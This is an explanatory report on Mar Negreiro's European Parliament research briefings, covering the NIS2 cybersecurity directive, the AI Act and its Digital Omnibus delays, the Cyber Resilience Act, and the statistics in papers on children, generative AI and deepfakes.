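# Mar Negreiro's European Parliament briefings on AI, children online and cybersecurity

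## Negreiro's role, how Parliament briefings work, and who wrote those on the AI Act

Mar Negreiro is a policy analyst at the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), the Parliament's in-house research department. Negreiro writes short public papers for members of the Parliament on cybersecurity law and children's lives online. The papers on children include one on age checks from 2023, separate papers on generative AI (AI that produces new text, images, audio or video) and deepfakes from 2025, and one on AI companions (chatbots designed for personalised, emotionally engaging conversation) from May 2026. The papers are published under the name Mar Negreiro, but the full name, Maria del Mar Negreiro Achiaga, appears at the bottom of the Parliament's *Review of the directive on security of network and information systems*, a web page that tracks the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive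 from proposal to law.

### EPRS and its formats

The European Commission proposes EU laws, which the Parliament and the Council, made up of member states' governments, amend and adopt. Members of the Parliament therefore vote on many bills outside their own expertise, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) briefs them. The Parliament formed EPRS on 1 November 2013 by bringing together several analytical and support services, according to the service's *About* page. Negreiro works in one of its four directorates, the Members' Research Service. The other three handle impact assessment and foresight, the library, and resources.

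The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) describes its mission in *About EPRS* as providing "independent, objective and authoritative analysis" for members, their staff and, where appropriate, committees. Besides its published papers, the Members' Research Service prepares confidential briefing material for individual members, according to the European Parliament's *Sources* page.

The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) publishes nearly 1,000 items a year, according to its *Publications* page. Its newsletter *Selected recent publications* (2018) sorts them into four categories: at a glance notes for a quick overview, briefings for a general one, and in-depth analyses and studies for more detail. Dunn (2016), in *European Parliament Research Service EPRS*, a short guide on a University of Leicester blog, gives the usual lengths as two pages for an at a glance note, up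 to 12 for a briefing and up to 36 for an in-depth analysis. Negreiro's papers on children and on NIS2 are all at a glance notes or briefings.

Negreiro's *Children and generative AI* (2025), an at a glance note, covers homework, disinformation, critical thinking, AI literacy, gender gaps, low-resource languages and three EU laws in only two pages. Most claims get a sentence or two and a link, so a reader who wants to know how a survey was done has to follow the link.

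Each briefing in the EU Legislation in Progress series covers one bill. EPRS updates it "at key stages of the legislative procedure", according to the catalogue entry for one of them, the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by Negreiro's colleague Maria Niestadt, shows the template. It covers a bill to amend the EU's AI law and sets out the problem, the main points of the proposal, what the Parliament and other institutions had said before, how the Commission prepared the text, what industry, campaigners and academics think of it, and what happens next.

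Posting dates on the EPRS blog are unreliable because new editions go up under the old date, so the edition date, where there is one, is the date to cite. The blog page for the AI Act briefing is dated 18 November 2021, but its text is from September 2024. Niestadt's blog version of the Omnibus briefing, posted on 12 February 2026, is also inconsistent within the text. According to its opening paragraph, the Parliament has yet to adopt a negotiating position, but according to a passage a few lines later, it has adopted one, reached a deal with the Council and approved the result on 16 June.

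According to the disclaimer at the end of Niestadt's paper, EPRS prepares the document for members and staff as background material for their parliamentary work. The content is "the sole responsibility of its author(s)", and readers should not take any opinion in it as an official position of the Parliament. Negreiro's papers do contain judgements. In *Children and deepfakes* (2025), for instance, Negreiro writes of a need for legal action and for more effort by industry. Those are an analyst's conclusions, and a news story that turns them into "the European Parliament calls for" misrepresents the document, because the Parliament takes official positions through votes and resolutions.

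Niestadt's disclaimer also includes a newer statement that AI was used to make the text more readable and that the author has reviewed any AI-generated content.

### Papers under Negreiro's name

Six papers are confirmed as Negreiro's:

- February 2023: the EU Legislation in Progress briefing on the NIS2 directive, in its final edition.
- February 2023: *Online age verification methods for children* (2023), an at a glance note that EPRS put on its blog that April.
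- February 2025: *Children and generative AI*, an at a glance note.
- July 2025: *Children and deepfakes*, a briefing.
- January 2026: the fourth edition of *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2022), an EU Legislation in Progress briefing with a blog page going back to December 2022.
- May 2026: *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (2026), a briefing written with Öykü Dilara Anaç.

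Negreiro's name is also on the Parliament's tracking page for the child sexual abuse bill, *New legislation to fight child sexual abuse online*. The page's reading list includes a November 2020 EPRS briefing, *Curbing the surge in online child abuse*, but gives no author, so this report does not list it among Negreiro's briefings.

The age verification note is a good example of the short format. Negreiro goes through nine ways of checking a user's age and points out weaknesses in four of them. Children lie when a site asks for their date of birth. A card payment of €0.01 proves that a card is valid but not who is holding it. Software that estimates age from a selfie makes errors, can be fooled with an older person's face and may process sensitive personal data. Parental consent is unreliable because services rarely verify that the consenting adult is the parent. Negreiro found in 2023 that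 children got round most of these methods easily and that the EU had no common guidance on them. One explanation offered is that services made for children do so little that many children prefer to lie to get into the adult version.

The child sexual abuse briefing concerns a Commission proposal of 11 May 2022. It would require messaging services, among others, to detect abuse material and grooming on their own initiative, which raises hard questions about private communication. Negreiro reports that the Council did not agree a position until 26 November 2025, and that negotiations with the Parliament began on 9 December. The briefing's one statistic on AI is that reports of AI-generated abuse material rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, an increase of 1,325%. The number of reports depends on how hard services look for such material as well as how much of it exists.

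### Who wrote on the AI Act

Negreiro's papers on children often draw on the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, but colleagues wrote the EPRS briefings on the Act itself. Tambiama Madiega is the named author of the main one, document PE 698.792, in its editions of June 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. The September 2024 edition is the text now on the blog as Madiega's *Artificial intelligence act* (2021). Niestadt wrote the March 2026 briefing on the Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that has since amended the Act. In it, Niestadt lists four earlier EPRS papers, none of them by Negreiro: one by Madiega, one by Niestadt and two by a third colleague, Marcelin, including a timeline of the Act's implementation.

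### What the Act requires

The AI Act regulates AI systems mainly according to what people use them for. It places duties on the companies that develop a system and put it on the market (providers) and on the organisations that use one in their work (deployers). The Act also covers a company outside the EU if people in the EU use its system's output.

Article 5 bans some practices outright, including social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character. It bans manipulative and deceptive techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The European consumer organisation BEUC objects to that condition in *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), arguing that it often leaves out psychological harm. BEUC campaigns for stricter rules, but its concern about the wording is justified, since a chatbot that makes a teenager dependent on it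 does damage that is hard to measure.

High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, testing and training data. They fall into two groups with different timetables. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including several in education. Negreiro's examples from the 2025 note are systems that decide on admission, evaluate learning outcomes, assess a student's level or detect prohibited behaviour by students. Annex I lists EU product safety laws, and an AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a product those laws cover, such as a medical device.

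Article 50's transparency rules require providers to make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI system, and to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video as AI-generated in a form that machines can detect. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose it. The scheme sets no further requirements for minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules because one model can serve thousands of uses, so classifying it by use doesn't work. All providers of these models have some duties, with exceptions for free and open-source models. The duties are stricter for models with what the Act calls "high-impact capabilities", which could pose a systemic risk.

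The rules on general-purpose AI were a late addition. The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 had the risk tiers but no chapter on general-purpose AI. The Council added provisions on it in its position of December 2022, and the Parliament went further in June 2023, after ChatGPT had appeared, with a layered set of rules for the underlying models. The Parliament, Council and Commission then negotiated the final text in closed meetings called trilogues and reached a deal on 9 December 2023. The Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council followed in May. The Act was signed on 13 June, published on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of this chronology comes from the European Parliament's tracking page, *Artificial intelligence act*, which Niestadt signs. One sentence on that page wrongly dates the Parliament's vote to March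 2023, though a later one gives the correct year.

### The Digital Omnibus and the new timetable

The AI Act's bans applied first, six months after it entered into force, and most of the other rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. By 2025 it was clear that the high-risk rules would not be workable by that date, because member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce them and the technical standards for compliance did not exist yet. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI to change the dates and lighten some duties.

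The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start six months (Annex III) or twelve months (Annex I) after it confirmed that standards or similar tools were available, and no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for those two dates to be fixed so that companies could plan. The Council and the Parliament's committees adopted the fixed dates. BEUC and other consumer and civil liberties groups opposed the delay altogether.

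They also had a reasonable complaint about procedure. The Commission carried out no separate impact assessment, arguing that its amendments were "technical in nature". Niestadt points out that the Commission's own guidelines call for one whenever a proposal will have a major impact or there are alternative policies to choose from. The Commission estimated that the amendments would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year, which is hard to reconcile with calling them merely technical.

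The bill moved fast because the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would otherwise have applied from the original date. The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026 and the Parliament on 26 March, and they reached a trilogue deal on 7 May. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, reports in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the regulation was adopted on 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline it was meant to move.

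| Duty | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| New bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

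The marking date is a compromise. The Commission and the Council had proposed giving older systems six extra months, the Parliament's committees had proposed three, and they settled on four. Newer systems got no extra time, and AKOS notes that the delay does not cover the other transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine.

In February 2025 Negreiro wrote that the Act "will apply in full from 2 August 2027". That was then the correct date for Annex I products, the last group in the original schedule. The Omnibus has since delayed it by a year, and the blog version of the note still has the old date. Another delay matters more for the note's subject, because the AI systems used in education that Negreiro lists as high-risk fall under Annex III. Pupils whose exams are graded by AI will get the Act's protection in December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.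 Negreiro gave no date for the marking of deepfakes, writing only that children would benefit from it "once implemented", which is still accurate.

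## The NIS2 Directive briefing and EU cybersecurity law

NIS2, formally Directive (EU) 2022/2555, sets cybersecurity duties for organisations in critical sectors such as energy, transport and health. Negreiro's *The NIS2 Directive* (2023) is a 13-page history of the law, from the failings of the 2016 directive it replaced to its entry into force on 16 January 2023. The paper is good on why the EU rewrote the rules and who wanted what. It is a weaker guide to organisations' current duties, because even this final edition describes them mostly as the Commission proposed them in December 2020, before the Parliament and the Council changed several.

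### What went wrong with the first directive

The 2016 directive (NIS1) was the EU's first general cybersecurity law. Governments had until May 2018 to write it into national law and until November 2018 to name the "operators of essential services" in seven sectors. Those operators had to secure their systems and report serious incidents. Search engines, cloud services and online marketplaces had lighter duties.

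The main flaw was that each government picked its operators in its own way. Negreiro's best example, from the Commission's evaluation, is that one member state left out certain major hospitals while another covered almost every healthcare provider. Governments also wrote different security and reporting requirements, gave their supervisors very different resources and did not share information systematically. According to the European Commission's FAQs, *Directive on measures for a high common level of cybersecurity*, they were reluctant to penalise anyone.

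However, Negreiro cites a survey in which 82% of organisations with duties under NIS1 thought it had had a positive effect. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, surveyed 251 of these organisations in five countries. Complaints in the Commission's public consultation, which drew 206 replies, were mostly about unevenness.

### From proposal to directive

The Commission responded by proposing to cover every medium-sized or large organisation in a listed sector, whether or not its government had named it. The proposal also added sectors, including telecoms, social media and public administration. It listed seven security measures and required organisations to send a first incident report within 24 hours and a final one within a month.

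The Dutch member Bart Groothuis led the Parliament's work on the directive. The industry committee adopted his report, which added research institutions to the scope, by 70 votes to 3 in October 2021. In the final deal, the Council got defence, national security, law enforcement, the judiciary, parliaments and central banks excluded, while the Parliament got central and regional government included. They agreed on 21 months for transposition, halfway between the Commission's 18 and the Council's 24. The Parliament approved the deal on 10 November 2022 by 577 votes to 6, with 31 abstentions.

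Most of the lobbying that Negreiro reports was about scope. GSMA, which represents mobile operators, wanted the rules to cover software and hardware suppliers. BSA, a software industry group, replied that the rules on cloud services already covered most software. DigitalEurope, another industry association, wanted the scope unchanged, and the consumer organisation BEUC found it too narrow. All four were commenting on the 2020 review of NIS1, before NIS2 was proposed, so they were not judging NIS2 itself.

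Two later opinions address the proposal. BEREC, the body of EU telecoms regulators, argued in May 2021 that telecoms security should stay under telecoms law, but lawmakers did not follow its advice. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, unions and civil society, preferred a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, to a directive, which all 27 must write into national law. Lawmakers kept the directive, and that choice led to much of the later trouble.

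### The briefing's figures

The opening statistics are the least reliable part of the paper. Negreiro cites a 2017 forecast by Cybersecurity Ventures that ransomware would cost the world US$20 billion by 2021 and hit a company every 11 seconds. Negreiro presents these figures as forecasts but doesn't compare them with what happened, even in the 2023 edition. Negreiro's colleagues Car and De Luca (2022) state the 11-second figure as fact in their EPRS paper *EU cyber-resilience act*, citing a 2020 Commission report that was probably repeating the same forecast.

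Some details are simply wrong:

- Negreiro writes that about 64% of the US population experienced a data breach in 2019. The link goes to a Pew Research Center page from January 2017.
- The summary box dates the proposal to 16 December 2021. The correct year, 2020, is in the text.
- Negreiro cites a Court of Justice case, C-58/08 *Vodafone*, as showing the need for clear rules on the scope of NIS1. The case reached the court in 2008, eight years before NIS1 existed, and was about mobile roaming charges. It is relevant only to the treaty article on which both directives rest.

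These problems do not affect the account of the legislative process, which matches the official record. But the introduction needs to be checked against its linked sources before it is quoted.

### Who has to comply

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022) lists sectors in two annexes. Annex I contains eleven "sectors of high criticality": energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, business IT services, public administration and space. Annex II adds seven other sectors: postal services, waste management, chemicals, food, some manufacturing, digital providers such as search engines and social networks, and research.

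An organisation in either list is normally covered if it is at least medium-sized by the EU's standard definition, with 50 or more staff, or a turnover and a balance sheet that both exceed €10 million. Some are covered whatever their size, including telecoms providers, domain name registries and the only provider of an essential service in a country. In *NIS 2 Directive*, the German think tank cep put the total at about 160,000 companies and public bodies.

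The directive then sorts them into essential and important entities. A large electricity company is essential, while a medium-sized one is normally only important. A food manufacturer of any size is also normally an important entity, because food is in Annex II. Both groups have the same security duties, but authorities supervise them differently.

| | Essential entities | Important entities |
|---|---|---|
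| Who | Large organisations in Annex I sectors, and certain others such as central government | Everyone else in scope |
| Supervision | Random checks and regular audits, without any suspicion | Only after evidence of a breach |
| Last resort | Suspending a licence, or seeking a temporary ban on the chief executive | Neither power is in the directive |
| Maximum fine must be at least | €10 million or 2% of turnover, whichever is higher | €7 million or 1.4% of turnover, whichever is higher |

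### What they have to do

Article 21 requires measures in proportion to the risk, the size of the organisation and the cost. The final text lists ten areas, three more than the proposal that Negreiro describes:

- risk analysis and security policies
- incident handling
- backups, disaster recovery and crisis management
- the security of suppliers
- secure purchasing, development and maintenance of systems, including the handling of vulnerabilities
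- checks on whether the measures work
- basic cyber hygiene and training
- cryptography
- staff security, access control and asset management
- multi-factor authentication and secure communications, where appropriate

Article 20 of NIS2 requires an organisation's management body to approve its cybersecurity measures, oversee them and take training. Members of that body can be held liable if the organisation breaks the rules. Negreiro's briefing leaves this out, although it is one of the bigger changes for companies. However, under recital 128, which Springlex (2022) reproduces, governments need not make managers liable in civil or criminal law for damage that third parties suffer.

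The reporting duty applies to "significant" incidents, which cause or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. Suppose a water company discovers one at 9:00 on a Monday. By 9:00 on Tuesday it must send an early warning, stating where applicable whether it suspects a malicious act or effects in other countries. By 9:00 on Thursday it must send a fuller notification with a first assessment of severity and impact. The final report, with the probable cause and the countermeasures, is due one month after that notification. If the incident is still ongoing then, the company must send a progress report, followed by the final report within a month of handling the incident.

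The negotiators kept the proposal's 24-hour deadline, but the first message can now be brief, with the assessment following at 72 hours. Negreiro's statement that they gave organisations more time than the proposed 24 hours is therefore misleading.

Negreiro describes the proposal's fines as "up to" €10 million or 2% of turnover, but in the directive the higher of those figures is the lowest maximum a government may set for essential entities. For important entities, the figures are €7 million or 1.4%. If an essential entity has a turnover of €800 million, national law must allow a fine of at least €16 million. For an important entity with the same turnover, it must allow at least €11.2 million. In both categories, the percentage gives the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million. The percentage applies to the turnover of the whole undertaking, so a small subsidiary of a large group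 faces a ceiling based on the group's turnover.

### Has NIS2 ended the fragmentation?

This is only partly true. The size rule removes most of the discretion behind the hospital example. Cloud providers, search engines, social networks and similar businesses answer only to the EU country where they have their main establishment, and the directive requires the Commission to set their technical requirements centrally.

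For everyone else, national rules still differ considerably. Article 5 lets governments impose stricter rules. They also decide whether to include local authorities and schools, whether to fine public bodies and whether to make organisations buy certified products. A company established in several member states falls under the jurisdiction of each, as the European Commission confirms in its FAQs, so it has to follow each country's law.

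Many of those laws were also late. The deadline was 17 October 2024, and the following month the Commission opened infringement proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states for not reporting full transposition. In May 2025 it sent 19 of them a second formal warning, the last step before it can go to court. The European Parliament's tracking page, which Negreiro signs, says only that all member states "must apply" the rules from 18 October 2024. That was the legal position, but companies in the late countries often had no national law to comply with.

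Under Article 23 of the directive, the Commission can reduce some of these differences by specifying the content, format and procedure of incident reports. This could spare companies that operate in several countries from filling in a different form in each.

### The proposals of January 2026

The Commission proposed amendments to NIS2 and a new Cybersecurity Act on 20 January 2026, before the directive's first scheduled review, due by October 2027. The existing Act, from 2019, gave ENISA a permanent role and created a voluntary EU system for certifying the security of digital products. Negreiro wrote two EPRS briefings that are on the NIS2 paper's reading list, one on the 2019 Act in July of that year and one with A. Belluomini in 2020 on the EU's cybersecurity competence centre.

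The amendments to NIS2 would clarify who is in scope, which the European Commission expects to reduce the burden on 28,700 companies, 6,200 of them micro or small. A new category for companies slightly above medium size would cut costs for another 22,500. The amendments would also simplify the rules on jurisdiction and give ENISA a coordinating role in supervising cross-border companies. If cep's total is about right, the 28,700 companies are nearly a fifth of everyone covered, which is a large number to still be unclear about after the law has started to apply.

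The most promising idea for reducing fragmentation is a certificate for an organisation's overall security, which would count as evidence of compliance with NIS2 across the EU. It is a long way off, because the Commission intends to request the scheme only once the new Act is in force, and ENISA would then normally have a year to draft it. Certification has been slow so far, with the 2019 system producing its first scheme in 2024.

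EPRS's *Revision of the Cybersecurity Act*, published on 12 June 2026, reviews the Commission's impact assessment. According to Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps*, EPRS found the case for reform strong but the analysis incomplete, with no separate section on proportionality. The Commission's scrutiny board had rejected the first draft of the assessment.

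As of early December 2026 neither proposal is law, and the 2022 text of NIS2 still applies in full. The most disputed part of the new Act would have let the Commission designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks, so that suppliers with ties to them could be excluded from critical infrastructure. Member states have reportedly dropped it for fear of Chinese retaliation (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, citing Politico). Individual suppliers such as Huawei would still face restrictions, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). Groothuis, who steered NIS2 through the Parliament, has criticised the retreat. Kitson's headline is premature, since the Parliament has yet to vote. *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework* (Tar and Newman, 2026) gives a provisional timetable of a committee vote in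 January 2027 and a plenary vote in March.

Another bill, the Digital Omnibus, would create a single entry point for incident reports. It is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law in July. On 21 October 2026 the Council agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and trilogue negotiations come next.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

NIS2 covers organisations, while the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers digital products. For example, a water company has to secure its network under NIS2, and the manufacturer of its routers has to make them secure under the Cyber Resilience Act. The two laws overlap on supply chains, because NIS2 also requires the water company to consider how securely its suppliers develop their products.

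The EPRS briefing on this act is by Polona Car and Stefano De Luca, not Negreiro. Their names are on its first page and on the fourth edition of December 2024.

The act applies to hardware and software that connects, directly or indirectly, to a device or network. Manufacturers must build in security from the design stage and maintain it throughout the product's life cycle. Car and De Luca give the example of Cayla, a talking doll that Germany banned in 2017 because anyone nearby could use its Bluetooth connection to listen to the child. They also report the Commission's estimate that the rules would cost companies €29 billion in total and save between €180 billion and €290 billion a year. The estimated saving assumes 20 to 33% fewer incidents, which nobody can check until the act has applied for some time.

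The Cyber Resilience Act entered into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in stages. The rules for the bodies that assess products have applied since 11 June 2026, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Manufacturers have had reporting duties since 11 September 2026, a date that Clifford Chance's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act is now a reality* also gives. The act applies in full from 11 December 2027.

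Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can also count towards the AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk system that is also a product under that act is presumed to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement if the product and the manufacturer's procedures for handling vulnerabilities meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements. The manufacturer's declaration of conformity must also show that the product reaches the level of protection the AI Act requires, including protection against attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data. Accuracy and robustness need separate proof. The AI Act's delayed rules for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027, nine days before manufacturers can rely on this presumption.

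## The 2025 papers on children, generative AI and deepfakes

*Children and generative AI* (February 2025) and *Children and deepfakes* (July 2025) make sensible recommendations, and the EU has since acted on sexual deepfakes, the worst problem Negreiro raises in them. As in the NIS2 briefing, the statistics are weaker than the recommendations. Three of the four most quotable figures measure something narrower than Negreiro's wording suggests, and the fourth is a forecast with no published method.

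### The argument of *Children and generative AI*

Children already use AI in apps, toys, games and learning software, often in products not designed for them. Age limits are the main protection. When Negreiro wrote, Anthropic barred under-18s from its chatbot Claude, and OpenAI asked for parental consent for ChatGPT users between 13 and 18. Google had just lowered the minimum age for its Gemini chatbot from 18 to 13 on student accounts, but did not train its AI on those users' data. Negreiro doubts such limits will do much, because children easily get around those on social media.

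The benefits depend on a tool's design. Children can learn from a tool that guides their writing, but they lose the practice if it produces the essay for them. AI could also make lessons more accessible to pupils with disabilities. Negreiro presents these as possibilities and cites no measured gains in learning.

Negreiro gives more space to the risks. Synthetic text and images are hard to recognise, especially for children. Pupils who rely on AI to do their research and writing may get worse at critical thinking, although Negreiro also reports a view that well-integrated AI tools could strengthen it. AI literacy, meaning the skills to use these tools and understand their risks, is unequal. Secondary schools and universities teach it more often than primary schools, and few member states have put it in the curriculum. AI tools are also less precise, and so less safe, in languages with little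 training data.

The worry about critical thinking has since gained some support. In *Artificial Intelligence in Classrooms*, a briefing for the Parliament's culture committee, Chounta (2026) cites the OECD's "AI learning paradox", in which general-purpose tools can improve performance on a task but somewhat reduce learning.

EU law does little about this. The AI Act's high-risk rules for education apply to systems that assess pupils, not to a pupil who gets a chatbot to write an essay. The Act's literacy duty, as adopted in 2024, concerned the staff of organisations that provide or use AI, so it could include teachers but not pupils. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms, bans advertising based on profiling minors, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives children's personal data special protection, but neither deals with learning.

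### Where the 77.1% and the 62% come from

According to Negreiro, 77.1% of 13- to 18-year-olds in a 2024 UK survey had used generative AI. The figure comes from *Children and young people's use of generative AI to support literacy* (Picton and Clark, 2024), which analysed the National Literacy Trust's annual school survey. It covers only the 92.2% of the age group who had heard of generative AI, so about 71% of all respondents that age had used it.

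Almost a third of the teenagers (32.7%) said they used it "rarely or never", and only 7.9% used it daily. The survey covered 15,830 teenagers, but the Trust recruited schools through its own networks, newsletters and social media, so the sample may not be typical.

Other results from Picton and Clark would have supported Negreiro's argument better. About one in five teenagers (20.9%) usually just copied what AI told them for homework, and a similar share did not check its answers. Among children aged 8 to 13, whom many services officially exclude or admit only with supervision, 75.3% had used AI. The share of teenagers using AI has since fallen to 66.5%, while regular use has risen, according to the National Literacy Trust's *Young people and teachers' use of generative AI to support literacy* (2025).

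There is a bigger problem with Negreiro's claim that expert linguists "incorrectly perceived 62 % of AI-generated content as human-created". The source is almost certainly Casal and Kessler's *Can linguists distinguish between ChatGPT/AI and human writing?* (2023). Casal and Kessler recruited 72 reviewers from the editorial boards of leading applied linguistics journals. Each reviewer read four research abstracts, drawn at random from a pool of four written by humans and four that ChatGPT had written from the same articles. They rated each abstract on a seven-point scale from "definitely AI" to "definitely human", with "not sure" in the middle.

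| Abstracts | Correctly identified | Everything else, including "not sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 33.7% | 66.3% |
| Written by humans | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| All | 38.9% | 61.1% |

So the 62% is roughly the failure rate for all abstracts, including the human ones. It probably reached the note through a university press release, which Dudley ran in *AI vs. Human Writing* under a headline saying experts were fooled almost 62% of the time. "Fooled" is also too strong, because Casal and Kessler counted "not sure" as a wrong answer. For the same reason, the 38.9% isn't comparable with the 50% that guessing would give.

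The experts still did badly. None of them got all four abstracts right, and one in eight got none right. But research abstracts are easy to imitate because they are short and formulaic, and the test didn't measure how well a ten-year-old can spot a fake video. The test also used a March 2023 version of ChatGPT, so the result is old.

### The argument of *Children and deepfakes*

The July briefing is about deepfakes, which are images, video and audio made or altered with AI to seem real. Making them once took powerful tools and skill, but free mobile apps can now do it. Negreiro says deepfakes are worse for children than for adults because children's cognitive abilities are still developing, so they find fakes harder to identify, and because they are more exposed to grooming, bullying and sexual abuse online.

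The second reason is much stronger. Adults are also poor at spotting deepfakes. A computer scientist writing in Fortune (2025) judges that deepfakes are now realistic enough to reliably fool non-experts in everyday settings such as low-resolution video calls. A child whose classmates share a fake nude of them suffers whether or not anyone believes it is real, so better detection skills would not help.

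Evidence of that harm has grown since the briefing. UN News' *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse,’ UNICEF warns* (2026) covers a study in 11 countries in which at least 1.2 million children reported that someone had turned their image into a sexual deepfake in the past year. *Infinite violations AI fuels surge in extreme child abuse imagery report finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, identified more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. The charity's figure is far smaller because it counts only files its analysts had found and assessed.

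Negreiro wants better tools against deepfakes, more effort from industry, AI literacy for children, parents and teachers, and proper enforcement of the AI Act and the DSA.

### Eight million deepfakes

The briefing's most repeated line is that people would share "a projected 8 million deepfakes" in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023. Negreiro very likely found these numbers in the UK government's *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, a case study on detection tools that also uses the word "projected" and gives no source or method for them. The case study came out by February 2025, and the briefing's summary also shares its phrase about tackling the threat at the "required scale and pace".

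The starting figure looks like a forecast too. In May 2023 a Reuters story, which survives as Inquirer News' *Deepfaking it* (2023), reported that DeepMedia, a company that makes detection tools, expected about 500,000 video and voice deepfakes on social media that year. If the 2023 figure comes from this estimate, nobody had counted those deepfakes either, and the figure leaves out still images, which are the easiest deepfakes to make.

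A rise from 500,000 to 8 million deepfakes in two years is sixteenfold, or a doubling every six months. Fortune gives the same totals, credits them to the security company DeepStrike and adds that annual growth is "nearing 900%". That percentage is wrong, because a sixteenfold rise in two years is fourfold a year, or growth of 300%. Growth of 900% a year would have produced 50 million deepfakes in 2025.

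A possible source for the six-month doubling is a much older count. In 2020 the detection company Sensity, formerly Deeptrace, had found 49,081 deepfake videos online and saw the number double nearly every six months, according to Discover's *Deepfakes*. Someone may simply have applied that rate to the 500,000. Later counts do not support it:

| Date | Deepfake videos found | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
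| December 2018 | 7,964 | Deeptrace |
| September 2019 | 14,678 | Deeptrace |
| 2020 | 49,081 | Sensity |
| End of 2020 | about 85,000 | Sensity |
| 2023 | 95,820 | Security Hero |

The figure for the end of 2020 comes from New Zealand's Classification Office, and those for 2018, 2019 and 2023 come from FactCheckNI's *Online safety in NI*, a fact-check of claims by Northern Irish politicians. If the number of videos had doubled every six months from 85,000, it would have reached about 2.7 million by the middle of 2023. Between the 2019 and 2023 counts, it doubled roughly every eighteen months.

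However, the counts came from different companies, and Security Hero clearly missed many videos. Sjouwerman (2023), in *Exponential Deepfake Porn is Out of Control And a Huge Security Risk*, summarises research shared with WIRED that found 113,000 new videos on the main deepfake pornography sites in the first nine months of 2023 alone. That is more than Security Hero's total for all deepfake videos. None of these counts include private sharing, and the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) points out that nobody knows how many altered pictures of classmates schoolboys send each other. Deepfakes are certainly multiplying, but there is no real evidence for either the 8 million figure or the growth rate.

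Later publications have come to present the forecast as fact. In February 2026 the UK government wrote in *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* that 8 million deepfakes were "estimated to have been shared", again without giving a method. In another case study, it now writes that around 8 million "were shared". In *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual ‘nudifier apps’*, a Euronews article on the deal of May 2026, Heinz and Batista Cabanas report that about 8 million deepfakes "were online in 2025" and that the European Parliamentary Research Service "found" this. Negreiro wrote "projected", but readers of the article would think that the Parliament's researchers had counted the deepfakes.

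### What 98% of deepfakes means

Negreiro cites the European Commission as saying that about 98% of deepfakes are pornographic. Euronews (2026) traces the figure to Security Hero's 2023 report. Security Hero found its 95,820 videos by searching deepfake forums and websites, and also looked through some of the most popular pornography sites. A search like that will find mostly pornography. Deeptrace used a similar method in 2019 and got 96%.

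The figure also covers only video, not still images or the cloned voices that fraudsters use, so "98% of deepfakes" should read "98% of the deepfake videos that one company found".

Negreiro's summary gives the 98% directly after the 8 million, but it would be a mistake to multiply them to get 7.8 million pornographic deepfakes. If the 8 million is based on DeepMedia's estimate, it covers videos and voices on social media, while Security Hero found 90% of deepfake pornography on specialised sites.

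Sexual deepfakes are still a substantial problem. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024), an academic study of a single website, found that in November 2023 the site hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people, which had been viewed more than 1.5 billion times in total.

### Why labels do not stop abusive images

The AI Act's main rules on deepfakes, the marking and disclosure duties in Article 50, deal with deception. They make sense for a fake speech by a politician, which does harm only if people believe it. But a fake nude of a 14-year-old humiliates her even if it is labelled, and Article 50 does not require her consent, forbid anyone to make the picture or give her any redress. Arkadiusz Mularczyk, a Polish member of the Parliament, is therefore plainly wrong about sexual images when he argues in Poland Insight's *Deepfakes, Disinformation, and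 Hate Speech* that telling viewers a video is AI-generated is all the protection they need. Machine-readable marks could help platforms find such images, but only if the AI tool adds them and nobody removes them.

The disclosure duty also does not cover people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes them. A teenager who makes a deepfake of a classmate therefore normally has no duty under the Act to label it.

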